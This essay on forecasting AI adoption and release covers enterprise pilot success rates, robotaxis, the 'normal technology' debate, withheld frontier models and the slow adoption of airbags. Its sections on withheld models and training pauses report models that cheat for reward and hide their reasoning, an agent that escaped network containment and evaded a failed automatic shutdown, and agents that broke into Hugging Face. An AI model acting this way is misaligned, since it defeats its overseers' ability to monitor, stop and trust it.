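Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), an article in Fortune, made the claim famous. The claim came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated how many organizations had reached each stage with general chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, and with custom tools, which are built or bought for a specific task.

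| Stage reached | Chat assistants | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Implemented, as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

The 95% includes every organization outside the 5% in the third row, and most of them had never piloted a custom tool. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reanalysed the figures, points out that about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. Challapally and colleagues make the same mistake as journalists when they write of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", and in different places they describe the 5% as a share of organizations, of pilots and of tools.

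The 25% is not a reliable rate either. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as seems likely, about ten organizations had piloted a custom tool and two or three had succeeded. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The 25% is also a share of organizations, so a company that succeeded with one pilot out of five counts as a success. A rate per pilot would require knowing how many pilots each organization had launched and how many it had deployed at scale. The interviewers asked for both numbers, but the researchers say they lack precise data on the total number of projects.

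The definition of success lowers the rate. A custom tool counted only if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that employees used every day but that only broke even would have counted as a failure. Most forecasters would call that tool deployed. The researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot, but large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so some of the failures were probably undecided cases. Chat assistants seem to have been judged by an easier standard, since the summary describes the 40% only as organizations that reported deployment. Part of the gap between 80% and 25% therefore comes from the difference in definitions.

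Another pair of figures shows that the data can't support firm conclusions. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built in-house. If both were success rates, the rate for all custom tools would have to lie between 33% and 67%, so it could not be 25%. Perhaps "deployment" here meant something less than a marked effect. But the two figures add up to 100%, and their table heading is "% of Deployments", so they may instead be shares of the successful projects.

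The researchers also had an interest in the result. They conclude that custom tools fail because they don't learn or remember, and they recommend agent systems like those that, according to Wiblin, all four of them were developing or selling. Yet in their own survey, the most common barrier was unwillingness to adopt new tools. A difference as large as 40% against 5% is still unlikely to be entirely an artefact, so Wiblin's view that the study is too weak to teach anyone anything about AI goes slightly too far. For a company that has started to pilot a custom tool, 25% is a usable starting estimate of the chance of a clear benefit within about six months, as long as the forecaster keeps the wide interval and raises the estimate if the question closes later or sets a lower bar for success.

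### What Deloitte's 25% measures

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) asked 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries to estimate what percentage of their organization's AI experiments had moved into production. A quarter of them answered 40% or more. The News International's headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), presents that quarter as a share of pilots, although the article's text makes clear that it is a share of respondents.

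The answer allows only a rough calculation of the deployment rate. If the top quarter of respondents had each deployed exactly 40% of their experiments and everyone else had deployed none, the average would be 0.25 × 40% = 10%. If the top quarter had deployed everything and the rest just under 40%, the average would be just under 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%. Organizations had therefore deployed between 10% and 55% of their experiments on average. The rate across all experiments could differ if organizations with many experiments deployed a smaller share of them.

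Deloitte ran its survey in August and September 2025, when many of the experiments must have been new. Of the respondents, 54% expected to pass the 40% mark within three to six months. All respondents were directly involved in their companies' AI work, and such people tend to be optimistic about it, so a forecaster should not treat this expectation as an outcome.

### Why chat assistants spread faster

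Surveys of general use give much higher figures, though these also depend on who is counted. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from about 20% in 2023. It estimates that the internet took around five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two. However, the 40% includes anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 8% of employees used it daily.

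*AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (International Business Times, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as finding that AI adoption among organizations reached 88% in 2025. The number seems to come from a McKinsey survey that counted an organization as an adopter if even one department used AI regularly. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, and in August 2025 about 10% said they used AI in producing goods or services. Both results can be right, since most American businesses are small. A forecast that "most companies will use AI" could have been judged true or false in 2025 depending on which survey was used to check it.

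An employee can start using a chat assistant within minutes, often free or for about $20 a month, and does not need anyone else to change anything. Many don't even ask permission. Workers at more than 90% of the companies that Challapally and colleagues surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. (A chart in their report labels the 90% as a share of employees, which is a much stronger claim.)

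A custom tool needs the cooperation of many more people. According to Deloitte, a small team can run a pilot in a few months with cleaned-up data, separate from the company's other systems. To put the tool into production, the company has to connect it to those systems, review its security and legal compliance, and then monitor and maintain it. A project planned for three months can take 18 months. Appel and colleagues found a related obstacle among businesses that use Anthropic's models through its programming interface. Complex tasks require a lot of background information, and some firms would have to reorganize their data at considerable expense to supply it. The price of using the models seemed to matter less, since the tasks businesses automated most often tended to be the more expensive ones.

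Some custom tools also fail because workers prefer chat assistants. A corporate lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her organization had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but that she drafted in ChatGPT because its answers were better. The purchase would count as a failed AI project, even though the lawyer was using AI for her work. As with Napster, the capability spread despite the failure of one product.

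People change their habits slowly, even when they have permission and a working tool. According to Deloitte, the share of workers whose employers gave them approved AI tools rose from under 40% to nearly 60% in a year. Fewer than 60% of workers with access used the tools daily, about the same as the year before. So at most about 36% of all workers (0.6 × 0.6) used an approved tool daily.

### Driverless cars

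Driverless cars show how long deployment can take when a mistake can kill someone. In 2007 six cars completed DARPA's Urban Challenge, a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic. Google started a driverless car project, now the Alphabet subsidiary Waymo, in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of the project's cars on public roads in Texas. Waymo opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, five years after that ride and 13 years after the Urban Challenge.

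Waymo's driverless service has since grown rapidly. By September 2026 it was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1.53 million rides in California, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Rides were up 50% from a year earlier.

Driverless taxis are deployed in California, but they are still a tiny part of traffic. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger. People drive more than 300 billion miles a year there, so Waymo's share was about 0.04%. If that share grew by 50% a year, it would take eight years to reach 1%.

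Several of the obstacles covered earlier have slowed robotaxis. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and it could not expand into Sacramento and San Diego until the state regulator gave its approval in August. California suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' competing service, in 2023 after an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise a year later. Money remains a risk for Waymo too. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some smaller ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

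Waymo reportedly plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A forecaster should discount these targets, as with the announced plans for carbon capture. A shortage of cars does not seem to have limited ridership in California recently, since rides fell 3% in the third quarter while miles driven without an assigned ride rose 50%. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have outgrown demand, though Waymo may also have been preparing to serve new areas.

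### Watson at MD Anderson

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a version that would recommend cancer treatments. The hospital tested the tool in a leukaemia pilot, but doctors never used it to treat patients outside the pilot. The hospital also switched to a new patient records system that the tool could not work with. The project stopped in 2016, after the hospital had spent about $62 million. University of Texas auditors criticized how the hospital managed the contracts but did not assess whether the tool worked.

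As a medical technology, Watson was closer to a laboratory prototype than to a working product that nobody wanted. The quiz had shown that it could answer general-knowledge questions, but had hardly tested whether it could choose treatments from incomplete patient records. The rate at which finished technologies reach deployment would therefore have greatly overstated its chances. Hospitals have remained cautious with newer models. In 2025, Challapally and colleagues found that they were still piloting AI mostly for documentation and transcription, with little change to clinical practice.

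### The dispute over how fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the slow cases are a better guide to the future than the fast ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, which is lowest where errors are dangerous. It takes time to turn a better model into a useful product, and more time for that product to change how an organization works.

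Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly but expect people and organizations to set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them.

Their opponents expect AI to remove such obstacles itself. The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. When AI can't yet do a job, a developer can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. In a footnote, Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a narrower version of the idea, that AI may now be able to figure out how to apply itself,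 a task that skilled workers did for earlier technologies.

How much this would help depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose an 18-month project consists of nine months of programming and data preparation, which AI can speed up, followed by nine months of security reviews, negotiation and staff training, which it can't. If AI does the technical part ten times faster, the project takes 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 months, a little over half as long. Even if the technical part took no time, the project would still take nine months. To shorten it further, the company would have to let AI do the reviews as well. theahura gives reasons to think that AI will be able to review a project, but not that managers, regulators or courts will accept its approval. New companies might skip many of these steps and take customers from established companies, but they could not skip a clinical trial.

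Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how quickly AI is spreading. The billion Gemini users fit the faster view, as does a 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue over the year to the third quarter, though some of that money pays for building AI models rather than using them. In Deloitte's survey, the share of leaders who said AI was having a transformative effect on their company rose from 12% to 25% in a year. But 84% of the surveyed companies had not redesigned any jobs around AI, and Waymo still accounts for very little of California's traffic.

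Rapid early use is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they are predicting when organizations will adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, put "early adoption" and "adaptation" in separate stages. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that no number of chat users would count against them. Their opponents are just as hard to refute, since they are mostly talking about AI more capable than today's. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference talk from July, Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. To test how close such a break is, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write open-ended research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, but the result doesn't measure how quickly people adopt what AI can already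 do.

A 2023 expert survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated, and told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption in both questions. The median forecasts were 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that full automation also requires deployment, which would imply a 69-year adoption lag. Since both questions excluded adoption, the gap mainly shows how much the answers depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations, and it gives little support to the slower view.

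The time from pilot to production in similar companies would be a better test. If AI is removing the obstacles to its own deployment, this time should fall with each generation of models, starting in software, where AI can do most of the work and check the results. If large companies still need 18 months to move from pilot to production in 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a much stronger case.

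Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they find it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. A forecaster can give weight to both views without finding one. Suppose the forecaster gives the slower view 70% and the faster view 30%, and the question is whether half of American hospitals will be using AI to draft treatment plans by the end of 2029. If the chance is 15% on the slower view and 50% on the faster one, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 26%. For a new feature in a chat assistant that people already use, the chances of wide use might be 85% and 95%, which gives 88%. The dispute matters much more for the hospital forecast, where the two views differ by 35 percentage points, than for the chat forecast, where they differ by 10.

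## Forecasting the release and use of a frontier AI capability

Non-deployment rates describe technologies that already worked, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether a developer will achieve a new AI capability. The link is funding, because if customers don't use today's models, AI companies earn less, attract less investment and can buy less computing power to train the next ones. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power and investment among the useful inputs for forecasting. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* reports that big technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that providers have more demand than they can serve.

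The link is also fairly weak. Suppose developers triple the computing power behind their largest training runs every year, until a wave of failed products halves what they can spend. If the tripling then resumes, they are about seven and a half months (log 2/log 3 of a year) behind schedule. A forecaster who had expected a capability at the end of 2027 would move the date to the middle of 2028. Poor sales would have to stop the growth in computing power altogether to justify a much longer delay.

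Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, the rates apply directly.

### From a starting rate to a forecast

A forecast of release takes five steps:

1. Fix the question: the capability, the standard it must meet, who must be able to use it, and the closing date.
2. Pick a starting rate from technologies that had reached the same stage, with a similar party deciding and paying.
3. Convert the rate to the time available.
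4. Adjust for what differs in AI.
5. Estimate the chance of a common cause that stops every developer, and combine the numbers.

Whether a forecast of an AI release proves correct can depend on whether it refers to a model or a particular capability, as OpenAI's Astra shows. In August 2026 the company slowed the model's release because it might be too capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company still planned to release the model broadly, but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

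The closest match for a starting rate is probably the 73% of transferred technologies that Sumitomo's business units brought to market, because a company that already sells AI models also has customers and a sales channel when its researchers demonstrate something new. The starting rate should be nearer 50% for a result with no product team behind it.

The 73% has no one-year deadline, so it needs converting. If adoption lags are exponential with a median of *m* months, the chance of release within *t* months is:

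P(released by *t*) = 0.73 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*))

With a median lag of five months, the chance of release within 12 months is 59%. A one-year median lowers it to about 37%, and a three-year median, which would suit many industrial products, lowers it to 15%. A lag of months is plausible for AI because a developer can start selling a finished model without building a factory. Five months is still an assumption, since developers don't usually announce when they first saw a capability in their own tests.

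### What differs in AI

When only one company has demonstrated a capability, other frontier companies have to achieve it before they can release it. If a competitor has an 80% chance of matching the capability in time and a 75% chance of then releasing it before the deadline, its overall chance of meeting the deadline is 60%.

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a developer that has released one can reach millions more people by adding computers. Competitors can also imitate a released model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Prices can fall quickly too. CFG cites an OpenAI executive who said the price of AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, a decline that took solar power almost 40 years. At that pace, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in nine months. A high price is therefore a weaker reason to expect an AI capability to stay unused than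 it was for carbon capture, although the newest models can still be expensive.

A capability can also reach the public through open-weight models. The best of these are some months behind the best commercial models, and a capability seen only inside a laboratory may be months ahead of anything on sale. If each gap is five months, open-weight developers will match the capability after ten months, in time for a one-year deadline. If each gap is eight months, they will take 16 months and miss it. The open-weight route therefore matters more for a two-year forecast than for a one-year one.

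A capability may also be less likely to reach the public if it needs more computing power than its developer can offer widely. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, OpenAI assembled 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Few customers could pay for that many agents. A forecaster should check how much computing power a demonstration used before assuming that anyone with a $20 subscription could repeat it.

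### One forecast, worked through

Suppose one company has demonstrated a capability inside its laboratory, and the question is whether any developer will release it to the public within a year. All the inputs below are assumptions:

- Four developers could release it in time.
- Each has a 60% chance of doing so if nothing blocks them all. This is close to the 59% above.
- The chance of a block on all four that lasts the whole year is 15%.

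The 15% could come from an 8% chance of a control problem that no developer can solve in time, a 4% chance of a government ban or an agreed halt, a 3% chance of a court order and a 1% chance of a credit crisis. If these are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.92 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99), or about 15%.

If nothing blocks all four developers, the chance that at least one releases the capability is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. Multiplying that by the 85% chance of no such block gives a forecast of 83%. If only one developer could release it, the forecast would be 0.85 × 0.6, or 51%. The 60% release rate applies only if there is no block, while the company rates used earlier to explain common causes already included the chance of one.

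| Assumptions | Each developer's chance | Chance of a block on all | Forecast with one developer | Forecast with four developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 60% | 15% | 51% | 83% |
| Median lag of a year | 37% | 15% | 31% | 72% |
| Block less likely | 60% | 5% | 57% | 93% |
| Block more likely | 60% | 30% | 42% | 68% |
| Developers cautious and block more likely | 40% | 30% | 28% | 61% |

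With four developers, the chance that something blocks all of them affects the forecast more than each company's own chance. Raising each developer's chance from 60% to 100% would lift the main forecast only from 83% to 85%. A forecaster should therefore spend most of the effort on what could stop all four. For a question about one named company, that company's plans and past releases deserve most of the attention.

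The four developers rarely have equal chances, although assuming they do is convenient. If the company that demonstrated the capability has a 60% chance and the other three have 45%, 30% and 30%, the forecast is 76%.

The forecast should also fall quickly if none of the four developers releases the capability. With a five-month median lag, the chance of seeing no release in six months is about 12% if nothing is blocking them and 100% if something is. Six months without a release would therefore raise the probability of a block from 15% to about 60%. Because less time would also be left, the forecast for the remaining six months would be only 31%. This calculation treats the developers as independent, and the fall would be smaller if they had all planned their releases for the autumn.

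A forecast of use also requires an estimate of how likely adoption is after a release. Suppose the question is whether a tenth of American law firms will be using the capability within two years of the demonstration. If people can reach it through a chat assistant they already have, the chance of that much use after a release might be 70%. Multiplying by the 83% chance of a release in the first year gives a forecast of 58%. If each firm has to connect a new tool to its document system, the chance after a release might be 15%, and the forecast 12%. Both forecasts are slightly too low because they ignore releases in the second year.

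### Models that companies hold back

The best current evidence on withholding is an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. The models have reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

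The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Even so, both companies accept that safety could slow releases. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements might slow them, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

These concerns should lower each developer's chance of release. They should also raise the chance of a block on all developers, because the companies share the methods that cause these problems. Mills describes how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches models to cheat for a higher reward. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, which makes cheating harder to catch. If no developer can solve these problems, having four developers does little to raise the chance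 of a release. The last row of the table represents this case, and the forecast is still 61%.

A company may also decline to release a model for ordinary reasons. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, its best model on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. Their abilities can reach customers in later models, so forecasters shouldn't count every unreleased model as a withheld capability.

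OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities only after it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, which Astra reached, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A "Critical" rating therefore means that release will probably be delayed or restricted.

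### How much a pause changes

OpenAI has also paused training. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

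Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. If they had delayed a release by that long, a one-year window would have shrunk to about 340 days, and the chance of release estimated from a five-month median lag would have fallen from 59% to just under 58%. A pause of a few weeks therefore hardly changes a one-year forecast, though it would matter much more to a forecast for the next two months.

The rules that followed could have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured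 safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If these requirements add two months to a median lag of five months, the chance of release within a year falls from 59% to about 51%. With four developers, each with a 51% chance if nothing blocks them all, the forecast that at least one will release the capability within a year is still 80%.

Developers have not all stopped at the same time. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models during a dispute, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concludes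 that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. These cases support treating most decisions to withhold a capability as separate.

That could change, because the chief executives of both companies have called for slower development. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive has also praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. An agreement on such limits would replace several separate decisions with one joint decision. But companies that agree to slow down may face legal trouble, and TechSpot reports that the executives' calls have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The 4% assumed above for a ban or an agreed halt could easily be too low for a forecast that runs to 2028.

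### Why an unreleased model can still matter

Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios. A model deployed internally at OpenAI can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI describes the move from isolated research to staff use as a major change in risk.

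Unreleased models have also affected people outside these companies. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A forecaster who asked only about public release would have missed both events.

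Internal use may matter most when companies use AI to build the next AI. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since engineers still direct and review much of the code and more of it is not always better. Anthropic published a more useful figure in a September post, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

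If Claude had done that 26% instantly while everything else went no faster, research would have been about 35% faster (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise over six months is a stronger signal than the level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic measures something slightly different, but a forecaster could use the threshold and Anthropic's measure together to decide when to review a forecast.

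A forecaster could ask, "Will the company's staff be using this capability in their daily work by the end of June?" Internal use is usually more likely than release, because the company needs neither customers nor safeguards against malicious users. It still isn't certain, because OpenAI's staff had to stop running its most capable models with tools during the September pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use resumed along with training.

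Withholding a model can bring forward a later release. If staff use the model to develop a successor that is easier to control, customers may get the same capability in the successor. That release would count in a forecast of whether the public will get the capability, but not in a forecast of whether the original model will be released.

### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the last 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. These results may make forecasts based on past technologies seem hard to defend.

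Todd's forecasts were among the better ones, but they were also far off. In March 2025 he expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of 2026 if trends continued. The best score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

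Deployment rates are not meant to predict test scores, so the revenue forecast is more relevant, because revenue reflects what customers pay to use AI. The error in that forecast suggests that AI has spread faster than people who relied on the usual pace of business growth would have expected. Neither result shows how often companies release what they have demonstrated.

A preference for the outside view does not fully explain the FrontierMath error. Todd extended recent trends in AI, which are also a kind of base rate, but from a closer reference class than the history of technology in general. His forecasts were better than most but still too slow. This seems to support choosing a closer reference class and allowing for a change of pace more than it supports giving up base rates. A forecaster who ignored past rates would have had to guess how much progress would speed up, with nothing to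 check the guess against.

A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August, five of its 12 had been settled and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were that AI would:

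- make radiologists obsolete
- write 90% of code
- be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- join the workforce as agents in 2025

Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 62%, and widely publicized predictions tend to be bold. Still, the one correct prediction was about a capability, while three of the four misses were mostly about use. People can underestimate how soon AI will be able to do something and still overestimate how soon others will use it, so the two scorecards don't necessarily conflict.

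One of the missed predictions also came true late, at least at one company. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and by September 2026 Claude was writing more than that share of Anthropic's own code. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive. If a leader announces a release in six months and every point in that range is equally likely, the chance of a release within a year is 50%. This is a useful check on the 60% assumed in the worked forecast, although Todd derived the rule from a period of unusually fast progress.

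The number of questions in an audit also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the forecasts that Todd scored depended on how fast AI improved over the same 18 months. When progress sped up, forecasters who had assumed a steady pace were wrong on most of them together, so a hundred such errors are closer to one observation than to a hundred independent ones.

Earlier forecasts erred in the other direction by expecting progress too soon, though this optimism was less uniform than people usually remember. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, taken near the end of the early hype. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. The famous predictions came from the optimists. A forecaster who corrected for their errors by expecting slow progress in 2025 would have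 underestimated it, so it would be unwise to correct for the errors of 2025 by simply making every predicted date earlier. It is safer to use a wider range of dates and give the early ones more weight than superforecasters did.

AI systems can now help with some of the estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. How well they handle conditional questions is still unclear, and the 60% in the worked forecast is conditional because it assumes that nothing blocks all the developers. A forecaster could instead ask an AI system whether a named company will release the capability by a given date, and whether a court or government will stop several companies by then. The answers can be scored when the date arrives. They would then add to the supply of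 settled AI forecasts to learn from, which Sarma and colleagues say is short.

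## Safety devices that worked but were adopted late or never

A company can charge customers for a new AI capability, but when it adds a safety device, it often pays for it while other people get much of the benefit, or while nobody can see the benefit at all. Deployment rates for products in general therefore probably overstate a safety device's chances of being adopted, and safety devices need their own reference class.

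Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, shows how hard it is for buyers to see the benefit of a safety device. NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, estimated that it would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year once every light vehicle had it, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Americans were buying about 16.5 million new vehicles a year, so the device would prevent one death for every 1,700 to 3,100 vehicles sold, and nearly every buyer would pay for it without it ever saving a life in their own car.

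Suppose a device costs the manufacturer $100 a car, prevents $500 of harm to the occupants and others, and raises what buyers will pay by $40. A manufacturer that adopts it alone loses $60 a car, although society gains $400. If the law requires every manufacturer to fit the device, none can undercut the others by leaving it out.

### Airbags

An American inventor filed the first patent on a car airbag in 1952. In 1970 General Motors told the government that all its cars would have airbags by 1975. In 1973 it cut the number of airbag-equipped cars it planned for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million to 150,000, and it eventually built about 10,000, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982). The option cost $225 ($1,079 in 2015 dollars), according to *The first airbag* (2015).

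General Motors dropped airbags after the 1976 model year and blamed weak demand, though its officials later acknowledged that the company had done too little to promote them. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) concludes that sellers would first have to address the fears and doubts that let buyers dismiss airbags as poor value. Both explanations may be right, but GM's sales are weak evidence of how well airbags would have sold with better promotion.

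Too few cars with airbags were on the road to show whether airbags saved lives, either. By early 1977 these cars had covered about 400 million miles, which Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, considered too few for valid statistics. At 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the national average a few years later, about ten deaths would be expected without airbags. The regulator thought airbags alone would prevent 40% of deaths, which would leave about six, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

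The US government repeatedly changed its mind about requiring automatic protection in cars, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices on the subject. In 1972 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to put automatic protection in all cars built after August 1975. It suspended the requirement in 1976, restored it in 1977 and rescinded it in 1981. The official who suspended it accepted that the technology was feasible but expected the public to resist. He had some reason to, because in 1974 drivers had hated cars that would not start until they buckled up, and Congress had banned any requirement for that feature.

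When the department restored the requirement, it assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. Forecasters should therefore expect companies to choose the cheapest way of meeting a safety rule, even if the regulator expects a better one.

The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the government had not justified rescinding the rule. According to the Department of Justice, the government issued a new version in 1984, to be phased in over four years from September 1986. It still let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts, partly because officials feared the public would turn against compulsory airbags.

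Airbags again sold poorly at first. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, writes that insurers expected Ford to sell them in 5% of about 350,000 Tempo and Topaz cars in 1986, or 17,500. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749. The option cost more than $800, and dealers had to order the cars specially. Ford temporarily cut the price to $295 in May.

Two months earlier, the regulator had made airbags a more practical way to comply by accepting, until September 1993, cars with a driver's airbag and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. Manufacturers could then sell driver's airbags in large numbers while they worked on the passenger side, and Ford, Chrysler and General Motors all announced plans to do so. By the early 1990s driver's airbags had become a selling point. A Ford executive attributed this more to press reports of drivers who had survived severe crashes than to the price cut or the company's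 sales campaign. Albaum was an executive at an insurer that supported airbags, but he interviewed people on both sides.

Congress barred the regulator in 1978 and 1979 from spending money to enforce the standard. In 1991, Congress ordered airbags for both front seats. The requirement covered all new cars from the 1998 model year, 25 years after General Motors first sold cars with airbags.

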